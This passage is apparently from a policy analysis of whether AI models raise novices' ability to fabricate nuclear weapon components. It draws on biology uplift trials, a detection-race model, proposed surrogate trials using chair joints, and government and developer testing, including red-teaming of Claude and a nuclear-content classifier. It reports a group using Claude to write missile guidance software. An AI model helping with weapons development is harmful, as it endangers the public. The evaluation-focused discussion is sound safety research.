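In the novice trial, one person had to pass all three core tasks, but a team does not need every member to be good at everything. Suppose participants had formed random teams, and a team succeeded if, for each task, at least one member passed it. The formula for repeated attempts, with people in place of attempts, gives the chance that at least one member passes a given task. Multiplying the chances for the three tasks gives the team's chance of success.

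| Team size | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 29% | 36% | 1.23 |
| 10 people | 62% | 71% | 1.14 |

These figures are calculated from the trial's uncertain success rates, so the difference between the columns could easily be chance. Even without AI, ten beginners who individually fail more than nine times in ten would pass all three tests between them more often than not. The trial's low completion rate therefore gives little reassurance about groups. As with repeated attempts, adding people makes success more common but lowers the ratio of success with AI to success without it.

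The calculation overstates how well teams would do, because the trial supplied the materials for each task separately. In a real project, each member starts from the previous member's output, so a fault that one member misses carries over into the next task.

Pooling knowledge appears to matter too. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about level with teams of top virologists, who did far better than individual experts. Some of the teams' advantage must come from choosing top people for them. Still, a model that matches a team of specialists on a written test offers more to a person without a team than to a programme that already employs one.

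A team can also catch some of a model's mistakes. In the last section's example, where accidents ended the effort, wrong advice to one beginner in four cancelled the benefit of AI. If a colleague caught four out of five of those errors, the rate would fall to one in 20 and most of the benefit would return. The colleague would have to know the subject and check independently. Two people who each miss a given mistake 30% of the time will both miss it 9% of the time if they check independently, but nearly 30% of the time if they both ask the same model and accept its answer. Judging by the suturing study, asking the model again would not help much.

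An established team is better placed than a lone novice to use a model safely, but it has fewer gaps for a model to fill. Which of these matters more probably depends on the programme. A small group with sound general training but a missing speciality might gain the most, and neither the biology trials nor the nuclear histories include such a group working with a model.

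## Which biology findings carry over, and who disagrees?

Nobody has published a study of a group learning nuclear fabrication with AI, so claims about how AI would affect such a group are based on argument. The four common arguments lead to different conclusions.

### Does AI help less where the work is less forgiving?

The usual case for reassurance has four premises:

1. AI gave beginners little help with laboratory biology.
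2. Laboratory biology was forgiving, because beginners could see results within days and try again.
3. Nuclear fabrication is much less forgiving.
4. The less forgiving the work, the less AI helps.

If all four hold, AI will help beginners even less with nuclear fabrication than it did with biology.

Mistakes did have minor consequences for participants in the biology trials. The description of nuclear fabrication fits plutonium and explosives work but not precision engineering, where feedback is quick and mistakes also have minor consequences, so the argument covers at most two of the three crafts.

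It is less certain that AI gave beginners little help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all their tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that models helped at all. If the true figure were near the top of that range, AI could help less with plutonium work than with cell work and still double a beginner's chances.

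A defender can reply that a ratio means little when hardly anyone succeeds. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 1.32 gives about 8.7%, so more than nine in ten would still fail. That is a good reason to expect few beginners to succeed, but it doesn't show whether AI helps less in harder work.

The last premise is the weakest. Unforgiving work allows few attempts, and advice may help more when someone gets only one or two. The earlier arithmetic supports this, since retries shrink the proportional gain from AI, but no trial has tested it by limiting attempts. The best defense of the premise is that bad advice also does more damage when mistakes can't be undone.

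The biology trial offers some evidence for the premise. The clearest gain was in cell culture, and there was no gain in cloning, which required an exact result. But participants could retry cloning as often as time allowed, so it was unforgiving only about accuracy.

The more modest claim that most beginners would fail at plutonium or explosives work with or without AI still holds, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about uplift.

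### Can AI stand in for scarce experts?

Allison and Herzog make the most developed case that AI will lower nuclear barriers. They point out that weapons programmes have needed people with rare expertise. General-purpose models are acquiring some of that expertise, even though no company wants to sell a nuclear model, because developers earn more from models that are good at all of science and engineering. A state could therefore use a model in place of some of the experts it lacks. States that once thought a weapon too complicated might then consider it feasible.

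Their boldest claim is that, in the worst case, models may rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, "especially in compressing tacit knowledge". They do not define the phrase, but elsewhere write of AI automating the transfer of such knowledge. Neither of the two works they cite in support is a trial. One is a philosophy article on whether language models themselves have tacit knowledge, not on whether people can acquire it from them. In a note, they concede that high test scores can mislead because such scores do not necessarily amount to human competence.

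Most of the article is a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help states build weapons secretly and technologies that help others catch them. One index, P, stands for a state's ability to avoid detection, and another, D, for the international community's ability to detect. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detectors begin well ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, while D rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The expected number of undetected attempts over T years is:

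R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(D_t)] dt

Here λ is the yearly rate of secret attempts and Pr(D_t) is the chance that monitors detect one, which falls as P catches up with D. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R). Allison and Herzog set λ at 5% a year, assuming that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme. In a second version, λ can rise up to fourfold once the balance clearly favours concealment. The table gives their results for ten years with ordinary improvements in detection.

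| Scenario | Nominal doubling time of P | Chance of an undetected attempt, fixed rate | Chance if states respond to the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 30% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 76% |

These figures assume that AI lowers the barriers at a given speed, so they are not evidence that it does. The assumed speeds come from the spread of 3D printing and satellite imagery, the pace of progress in computer chips, the interval between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models, and a reported seven-month doubling of some AI capabilities. None of these measures what a person can make. The biology trial is relevant because its participants used o3, among other models, and gained modestly at best. But nobody ran the same trial with GPT-4, so the trial cannot show whether o3 doubled what people could do in the lab.

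The model also has no variable for failed fabrication, so a state that avoids detection counts as a successful breakout even if its staff can't make the parts. Allison and Herzog cap P to represent limits of material and physics, but not of manual skill. The states in the model also already know how to produce nuclear material, unlike beginners with a chatbot. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking about policy, not as a forecast, and it is useful for comparing detection policies. But it can't support the claim that AI lowers the skill barrier, because that claim is one of its assumptions.

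The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has suggested that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they did in the past when tacit knowledge was missing and institutions were weak. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is commercial and widespread, so most states will already have skilled users. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. The analogy does not fit fabrication very well, because drone racers could already fly drones, but being good with a chatbot does not mean someone can work metal. In the biology trial, people with more experience of language models did no better at cell culture.

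Other sceptics reject the claim about tacit knowledge. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports a webinar at which Ian Stewart, director of the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said that AI will not help states build weapons they could not otherwise build, partly because there is no evidence that language models can transfer the tacit knowledge needed. That is true of nuclear work, where nobody has published a test. But the cell culture result shows that beginners can learn some supposedly tacit skills from a screen, although it is unclear how many nuclear skills can be learned this way.

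There is better evidence that AI can replace experts who work on a computer. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report on a group in northern Yemen with three rocket and missile projects. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, and divided the coding, research and review among several copies of the model. This is a real case of people with hostile aims using AI to make up for missing specialists. However, the account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and the work was programming and simulation, where a model can produce the finished product itself.

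The head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration writes in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that his laboratories used a commercial AI model and 3D printing to develop Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a warhead would meet in flight. The vehicle is not a weapon. He says this approach got around a shortage of engineering talent and could perhaps cut the cost of each flight test tenfold. AI did much of the design work and a printer did much of the shaping, which makes this the closest published case to AI replacing skill in precision engineering.

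However, the laboratories had some of the world's most powerful computers, and their engineers set the requirements, refined the designs and made the final choice. The same official writes that an outsider could not get anything useful by simply telling AI to design a nuclear weapon. He has reasons to promote the programme and to reassure the public, but his two claims are compatible, because a model can save experts a great deal of work and still be of little use to people who cannot judge its output.

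The argument is therefore most convincing when the expert's product is a document, a program or a design file. For hands-on work, it also depends on people being able to turn a model's advice into skill, and the biology trials show that they often fail to do this.

### Does skill matter without the material?

On another view, it hardly matters whether a beginner could learn to shape the metal, because a chatbot cannot supply the fissile material. Stewart likewise says that AI cannot "magic up" fissile material.

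The Frontier Model Forum took a similar position in January 2026, writing that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge, and that the nuclear field has protective physical barriers that biology and cybersecurity lack. It suggested that testing and strengthening security at nuclear facilities might do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do.

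The workshops behind this position deliberately excluded weapons development and did not compare the difficulty of getting material with the difficulty of fabricating it. The Forum's statement about knowledge is therefore a judgement by nuclear security specialists. The Forum also represents AI developers, who would benefit if the burden of prevention fell on nuclear plants. But it also proposes safeguards in AI models, and many specialists with no stake in AI agree that material is the main obstacle.

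One objection is that later steps still matter even if the first is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1% chance of getting nuclear material and, if it does, a 10% chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is 0.1%. If AI raised the second figure to 14%, the overall chance would be 0.14%, still tiny but 40% higher. People who care about the total risk can reasonably call that change negligible, but those who think the harm would be enormous may disagree.

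The objection is stronger for anyone who already has material. A shortage of material does not stop Allison and Herzog's ten or so states, because they could produce their own. Thieves who succeed still need time for fabrication, and governments can use that time to look for what they stole. Dennis saw value in a lack of know-how for this reason in his CIA journal article. An AI model that only sped up the work would give governments less time to search, even if the group would eventually have succeeded without it.

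AI might also weaken the material barrier. The Forum's experts thought models could help people combine scattered public information about a facility, plan an attack on it or deceive its staff. Allison and Herzog add that AI could help states produce material in smaller and less visible facilities. Both claims are projections, and the Forum calls its list preliminary. The Forum also notes that nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of security, so better planning alone might not be enough to defeat them.

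The material argument is persuasive about lone beginners and much less so about governments. Even for beginners, it is a reason to think that fabrication skills matter little to the overall danger, but it doesn't show how much AI would improve those skills. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists an increased risk of proliferation and nuclear terrorism among its three main risks, but sets aside whether AI could give "uplift" to people with little capability. Two of the more substantial documents on AI and nuclear security therefore exclude the question that the biology trials were designed to answer.

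### Do models know less about secret work?

Language models learn mostly from published material. Biologists publish a great many protocols, troubleshooting guides and videos, while governments classify part of what their staff know about making nuclear parts. Models should therefore know less about nuclear fabrication than about wet-lab biology, and help beginners less with it.

The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration provides some support for the premise that secrecy leaves a gap in what models know. The AI project behind Aires Tide draws on classified government data, and an industry team spent most of a year installing a commercial model on a secure computer at Los Alamos. The laboratories presumably would not do this if the public record contained everything they needed.

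The main objection is that ordinary metalworking and engineering are well documented. A model trained on machinists' handbooks, welding forums and materials science textbooks can explain much of what a beginner in any workshop needs first. Carrigan's history of weapons programmes fits this, since many of the scientists had learned relevant skills in civilian laboratories. The argument from secrecy therefore barely applies to precision engineering. It applies in part to explosives work, where industry has published much about safety and general practice, and is strongest for plutonium.

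A defender can answer that general knowledge of metals would not warn a beginner where plutonium behaves differently.

Secrecy also holds back people without AI, so it could raise or lower the risk ratio. A model may even have an advantage where the public record is thin but not empty. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about nuclear facilities, arguing that openness posed less risk when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand, and that models can now do much of that work. The same could be true of scattered technical literature, although nobody has published a comparison for fabrication.

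AI developers do not seem to rely on secrecy alone. Wilkins (2026), in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*, reported in October that Google's AI laboratory was looking for nuclear experts to help prevent misuse. A company might hire such experts because it has found a problem or to find out whether there is one. Developers can also widen the gap by removing sensitive text from training data, but the Forum describes how well this works as an open question.

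Secrecy probably makes models worse at the specifically nuclear parts of the work, but they wouldn't necessarily give less uplift. The knowledge needed for much of the work was never secret.

### The biology findings one by one

These arguments often concern different people. Allison and Herzog's model is about states, the Frontier Model Forum considers thieves and saboteurs, and the National Nuclear Security Administration describes its own experts. Only the argument that the work is unforgiving is about beginners, as the trials were, so the table below covers only beginners. Its entries for the three crafts are inferences from how the work differs, since nobody has tested them.

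| Biology finding | Probable cause | Nuclear metallurgy | Explosives work | Precision engineering | Confidence that it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear gain end to end | A step that stopped most people with or without AI, and too few finishers to detect a gain | Cause probably present, as faults can be hidden | Cause probably present, as tests destroy the piece | Less likely, as measurement reveals many errors | Moderate for the hard step, low for the size of any gain |
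| Faster starts and further progress | Models explain well-documented routines clearly | Partly present, mainly for general metalwork | Partly present, for published industrial practice | Present | Moderate |
| Large gains on paper, small ones at the bench | On paper the model can do the task, but at the bench a person must | Present | Present | Present, but weaker where a machine works from a file | High that a gap exists, low for its size |
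| Video rated the most helpful resource | Watching conveys movement and appearance better than text | Present, but probably few public videos of nuclear metals | Present, but probably few detailed public videos | Present, with many videos | Low |
| Forecasts too optimistic about beginners | Specialists underestimate how often beginners fail | Probably present | Probably present | Weaker, as colleges train beginners and know how they do | Moderate |

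All the causes in the table are uncertain even for biology. Hong and colleagues warn that participants chose which tasks to attempt, that some tasks opened later than others and that some had prerequisites. They therefore cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on a single task from the effects of that task's difficulty and timing.

The trial's size partly explains why it found no clear end-to-end gain, and to that extent the result isn't evidence about any craft. The pattern in which one stage stops most people may carry over. It appeared in cloning, on the second day of the Los Alamos pilot and in RAND's harder hacking challenges, so it doesn't seem to depend on cells or manual work. These results don't identify the equivalent stage in metallurgy or explosives work, or show whether a model would be good at it.

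RAND's hacking study also found faster starts, but these help less where mistakes are dangerous. A biology participant who got further and then failed lost some reagents, but a beginner in explosives work who got further would reach the hazardous stages sooner, with no better chance of finishing safely.

The gap between performance on paper and at the bench is the finding most likely to carry over, because in all three crafts a person still has to handle the material and notice when something is wrong. The gap should be narrowest in precision engineering, where computer-controlled tools and printers can turn a file directly into a part. Aires Tide is an example, though experts did the work. Someone still has to set up the machine and check the result.

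Findings about video depend heavily on what is available and on the kind of AI people used. YouTube's top ranking in the trial reflects participants' opinions, not a measured effect on success. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI might be more useful to novices through interfaces better suited to demonstration, such as augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees. If so, video's advantage over chat may not last.

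Of the biology findings, over-optimistic forecasting has the most support from nuclear history. The wartime planners at Los Alamos and the leader of the Soviet project both first expected to need a few dozen people, and both needed many times more. They were planning whole programmes rather than predicting how beginners would do, but they made the same kind of mistake. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects across social science.

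This is a reason to discount confident predictions that beginners with AI will soon be making weapon parts, but not to discount predicted uplift by as much. The virologists overestimated the beginners most, yet they may have been about right on the uplift ratio.

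## Could the question be tested directly?

Nobody could responsibly run a direct trial, in which beginners would attempt nuclear fabrication and half of them would have help from an AI model. Such a trial would otherwise be the obvious alternative to relying on specialists' forecasts, which are poor even in biology.

### Why the direct trial is out of reach

The first obstacle is safety. Plutonium and high explosives are too dangerous to meet the standard that Romero-Severson and colleagues set for trial tasks, even if no one makes a mistake. They also recommend formal ethical review where the law does not require it, and no review board is likely to accept a risk of death to get a better estimate of a risk ratio.

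The organisers also could not get the materials. Lackner and Kara write that weapons-usable material is mostly kept in highly secured facilities behind armed guards. Governments control who may hold it and who may see weapons information, so a university could not give either to volunteers. Secrecy also makes the test harder to design. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), AI developers without realistic information about threats struggle to decide what result should worry them.

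A successful trial would also do harm, because anyone who passed would leave with the skill that the trial was meant to warn about. The transcripts would be dangerous too, since a record of successful coaching in weapons work would amount to a tutorial. Yet Rodriguez and colleagues could show where the models had gone wrong in the biology trial only because they had transcripts of the advice.

An existing weapons programme could avoid some of these problems by giving AI to half of its trainees, who will learn the work anyway. The practical barriers may be falling. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration has authorised its first cloud computing environment for secret and restricted data, though for scientific work rather than testing models. No programme has announced such a comparison,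 and it would test screened employees with instructors, not a beginner alone with a chatbot.

### What makes a good substitute task

That leaves surrogate tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues list five properties that a task for measuring uplift should have, in order of importance:

1. *Safe*: no hazard to participants or observers, who should be present throughout.
2. *Resolving*: very few people, or none, can complete it without AI. If most can, there is no room for uplift to show.
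3. *Representative*: it resembles what someone would do under an explicit account of who the person is, what they want and what equipment they have.
4. *Segmented*: it divides into parts, and a participant who fails one part can still attempt the next.
5. *Objective*: the result depends as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

For nuclear work, the first property conflicts with the third. Much of what distinguishes plutonium and explosives work from other trades is the danger and behaviour of the materials, and a safe task removes both. Secrecy makes the conflict worse, because somebody who knows the real work would have to confirm that a surrogate resembles it, and explaining the resemblance in detail would disclose what the real work demands.

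The other properties conflict as well. Segmentation makes a trial more informative because every participant attempts every stage, but in a real job a fault in one stage carries over into the next. Objectivity favours results an instrument can read, which leaves out the kind of judgment Livermore's designers had to exercise.

The Los Alamos researchers underrate a drawback of resolution. The biology trial came close to their ideal, but so few participants finished that it had little power to detect a moderate gain. A task that about a third of people complete unaided would leave room for improvement and still produce enough successes to compare.

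The researchers accept that finding a task that is both resolving and representative would take immense effort. They suggest choosing a task that fits the threat and making it harder with constraints such as a time limit. This suits the nuclear question well because some constraints could imitate the features that distinguish nuclear fabrication from biology.

### Varying one thing at a time

Vocational colleges already teach safe manual tasks with measurable results. In a trial, beginners could learn to make a glued joint for a wooden chair. A poor joint can look perfect from outside, but a machine can measure the load at which it breaks. Everyone would make one joint a week for up to eight weeks, and the organisers would randomly assign half of them to use an AI model. For each other comparison, they would also randomly assign each person to one of two conditions.

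| Comparison | Forgiving condition | Unforgiving condition | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback speed | Result the day after the test | Result just before the next joint, a week later | Number of joints and the time between them |
| Error cost | Enough wood for eight joints | Enough wood for two | Delay and detail of the results |
| Observability | Breaking load, plus a look at the broken joint | Breaking load only | Delay and number of joints |

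The last column matters because the three features tend to occur together. In an ordinary course, slow results also mean fewer attempts, so a trial that delayed the results without fixing the number of attempts would not show whether the delay or the reduced practice had changed the uplift. With a fixed weekly schedule, people who wait for their results make as many joints as everyone else.

The organisers would have to record every attempt, not just whether each person eventually succeeded. Retries shrink the risk ratio, and the organisers could otherwise mistake that for a real change in how useful the advice was.

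The main difficulty is the number of people the trial would need. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group to detect a gain of roughly 22 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size between two gains, such as the gain with fast results and the gain with slow ones, takes about four times as many people, or 600 in all. The same 600 people could be used for all three comparisons, since everyone has a condition in each one. If the difference were 11 points, the trial would need about 2,400 people.

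This is more manageable than it sounds because work on joints takes less time than work on viruses. With four-hour sessions, 600 people would spend at most about 19,000 hours, compared with nearly 24,000 scheduled hours in the biology trial.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would probably object to the whole approach. They think people vary too much for significance tests to make sense in uplift studies, and they want detailed records of how people use a model and what mistakes they make. Their rule of thumb for the size of the group with AI is one divided by the probability that the person of concern would give up after a failure. For a determined person with a 1% chance of giving up, that is 100 people. They reason that a trial should be able to catch uplift that happens about once in a hundred cases, but a group of that size would miss such an event 37% of the time. Their advice about recording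 mistakes is sound, and organisers could follow it while running a larger trial.

### What the surrogate would still miss

Such a trial would test the weakest premise in the reassuring argument, that AI helps less when the work is less forgiving of mistakes. It would not estimate uplift in nuclear fabrication. Even if limiting the number of attempts raised the risk ratio for chair joints, the effect could be much larger or smaller for another material.

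Danger is the hardest feature to imitate. A trial can reproduce scarcity by limiting the wood, but it cannot ethically expose people to the risk of being killed, which may make them more careful or stop them from trying. A bonus that shrinks with each failure would add some pressure, though Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that payment should never be large enough to coerce participants.

The models would also have far more information about woodwork than about plutonium. Organisers could test part of this difference by repeating the trial with a harmless craft that few people have written about. That would show how limited public information affects uplift, but not how often a model would be wrong about plutonium. A model might also refuse to answer questions about weapons work, whereas questions about chairs give it no reason to refuse.

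Eight joints cannot represent a long project in which many specialists depend on each other's work, and a fixed breaking load leaves no room for expert judgment. But colleges have both first-week and nearly qualified students, so a trial there could compare novices with trained people at the bench, which none of the biology trials did.

### What trials cost and how often to run them

The biology trial cost $1.9 million, which the co-author writing for METR places in the same range as leading biology benchmarks, estimating $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models soon outscore the experts, and developers can then no longer rely on the benchmark for reassurance.

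On this account, the main constraint is staff. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. The co-author thinks a practised team could work faster and that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model would be simple once participants have been recruited.

The co-author proposes running trials about every six months and using benchmarks for the releases in between. A trial takes months, but companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten safeguards later if a trial finds a problem. That assumption fails when the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because other people can then run their own copies.

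Romero-Severson and colleagues also think that trials are too slow to run for every release. They prefer one or a few large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps people. Researchers would then turn those moments into a benchmark of simulated text, images and sound for testing later models. Rodriguez and colleagues have similarly tested newer models on problems from the biology trial.

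Neither proposal mentions nuclear fabrication. Still, a surrogate trial might not need repeating every six months. Success rates go out of date with each generation of models, but a finding about how having only a few attempts changes the value of advice might last longer, because it depends partly on how people learn.

### What governments and developers test now

The most detailed public account of testing AI for nuclear risks comes from Anthropic. Staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that labels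 conversations as concerning or harmless.

Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts because the agency could not share secrets and the company had to protect users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right on 96.2% overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

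Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so even a small false-alarm rate can make most flags false. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, more than nine in ten of its flags would be false. Anthropic saw false alarms when news from the Middle East prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

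This safeguard sorts conversations by content, so its accuracy is not evidence about uplift. It does not measure whether the advice would have worked for anyone who tried it. The red-teaming also assessed only the model's answers. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), an official from the nuclear agency similarly described the aim in terms of outputs that could pose nuclear or radiological risks.

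Before releasing its o1 model, OpenAI also recruited nine experts in radiological and nuclear topics to question a version that had not been trained to refuse. In 2025, OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and advanced tests for this area.

Official testing has grown in 2026, though public descriptions seldom mention nuclear work. In May, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. In the announcement, CAISI referred to national security in general and did not say whether any evaluations covered nuclear weapons.

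The White House's newer programme, set up by an executive order in June, is for classified tests of models' hacking capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the voluntary framework was final by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published it on 10 September. The National Security Agency has a leading role, but its deputy director did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

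The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, as independent assessors. The same arrangement could work for tests of nuclear fabrication skills, whose results outsiders cannot check either.

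Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed result could reveal which questions a model answers well. But the agencies and companies could publish much more about their methods without that risk. They could say whether anyone has tested people as well as models, whether there was a comparison group, and whether the work was on paper or at a bench. So far, the public has a classifier's accuracy on invented prompts and a count of evaluations on unspecified subjects, and neither measures what a person could make.
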